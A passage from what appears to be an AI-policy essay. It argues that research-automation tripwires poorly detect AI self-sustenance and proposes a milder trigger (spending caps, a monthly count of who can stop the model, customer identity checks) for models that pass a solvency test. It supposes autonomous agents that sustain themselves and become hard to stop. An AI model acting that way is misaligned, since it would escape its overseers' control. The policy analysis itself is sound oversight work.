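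Karnofsky names autonomy as one of four areas of concern, but the tripwire he proposes for it is the automation of AI research, and none of his six tripwires is replication. Anthropic's current list is similar, but it is not independent support because Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. Research automation is a poor warning sign for self-sustenance because an agent needs far less ability to run a small business than to replace a laboratory's entire research staff.

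A milder trigger would suit self-sustenance better than a full tripwire. If a model passed the solvency test, its developer could still release it on schedule but require spending caps, a monthly count of who can stop it, and identity checks for customers who run it as an unattended agent. Reaching Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint similarly led to more testing and faster preparation instead of automatic restrictions. Developers could accept a milder trigger without first agreeing on whether such agents could ever cause $10 billion in damage.
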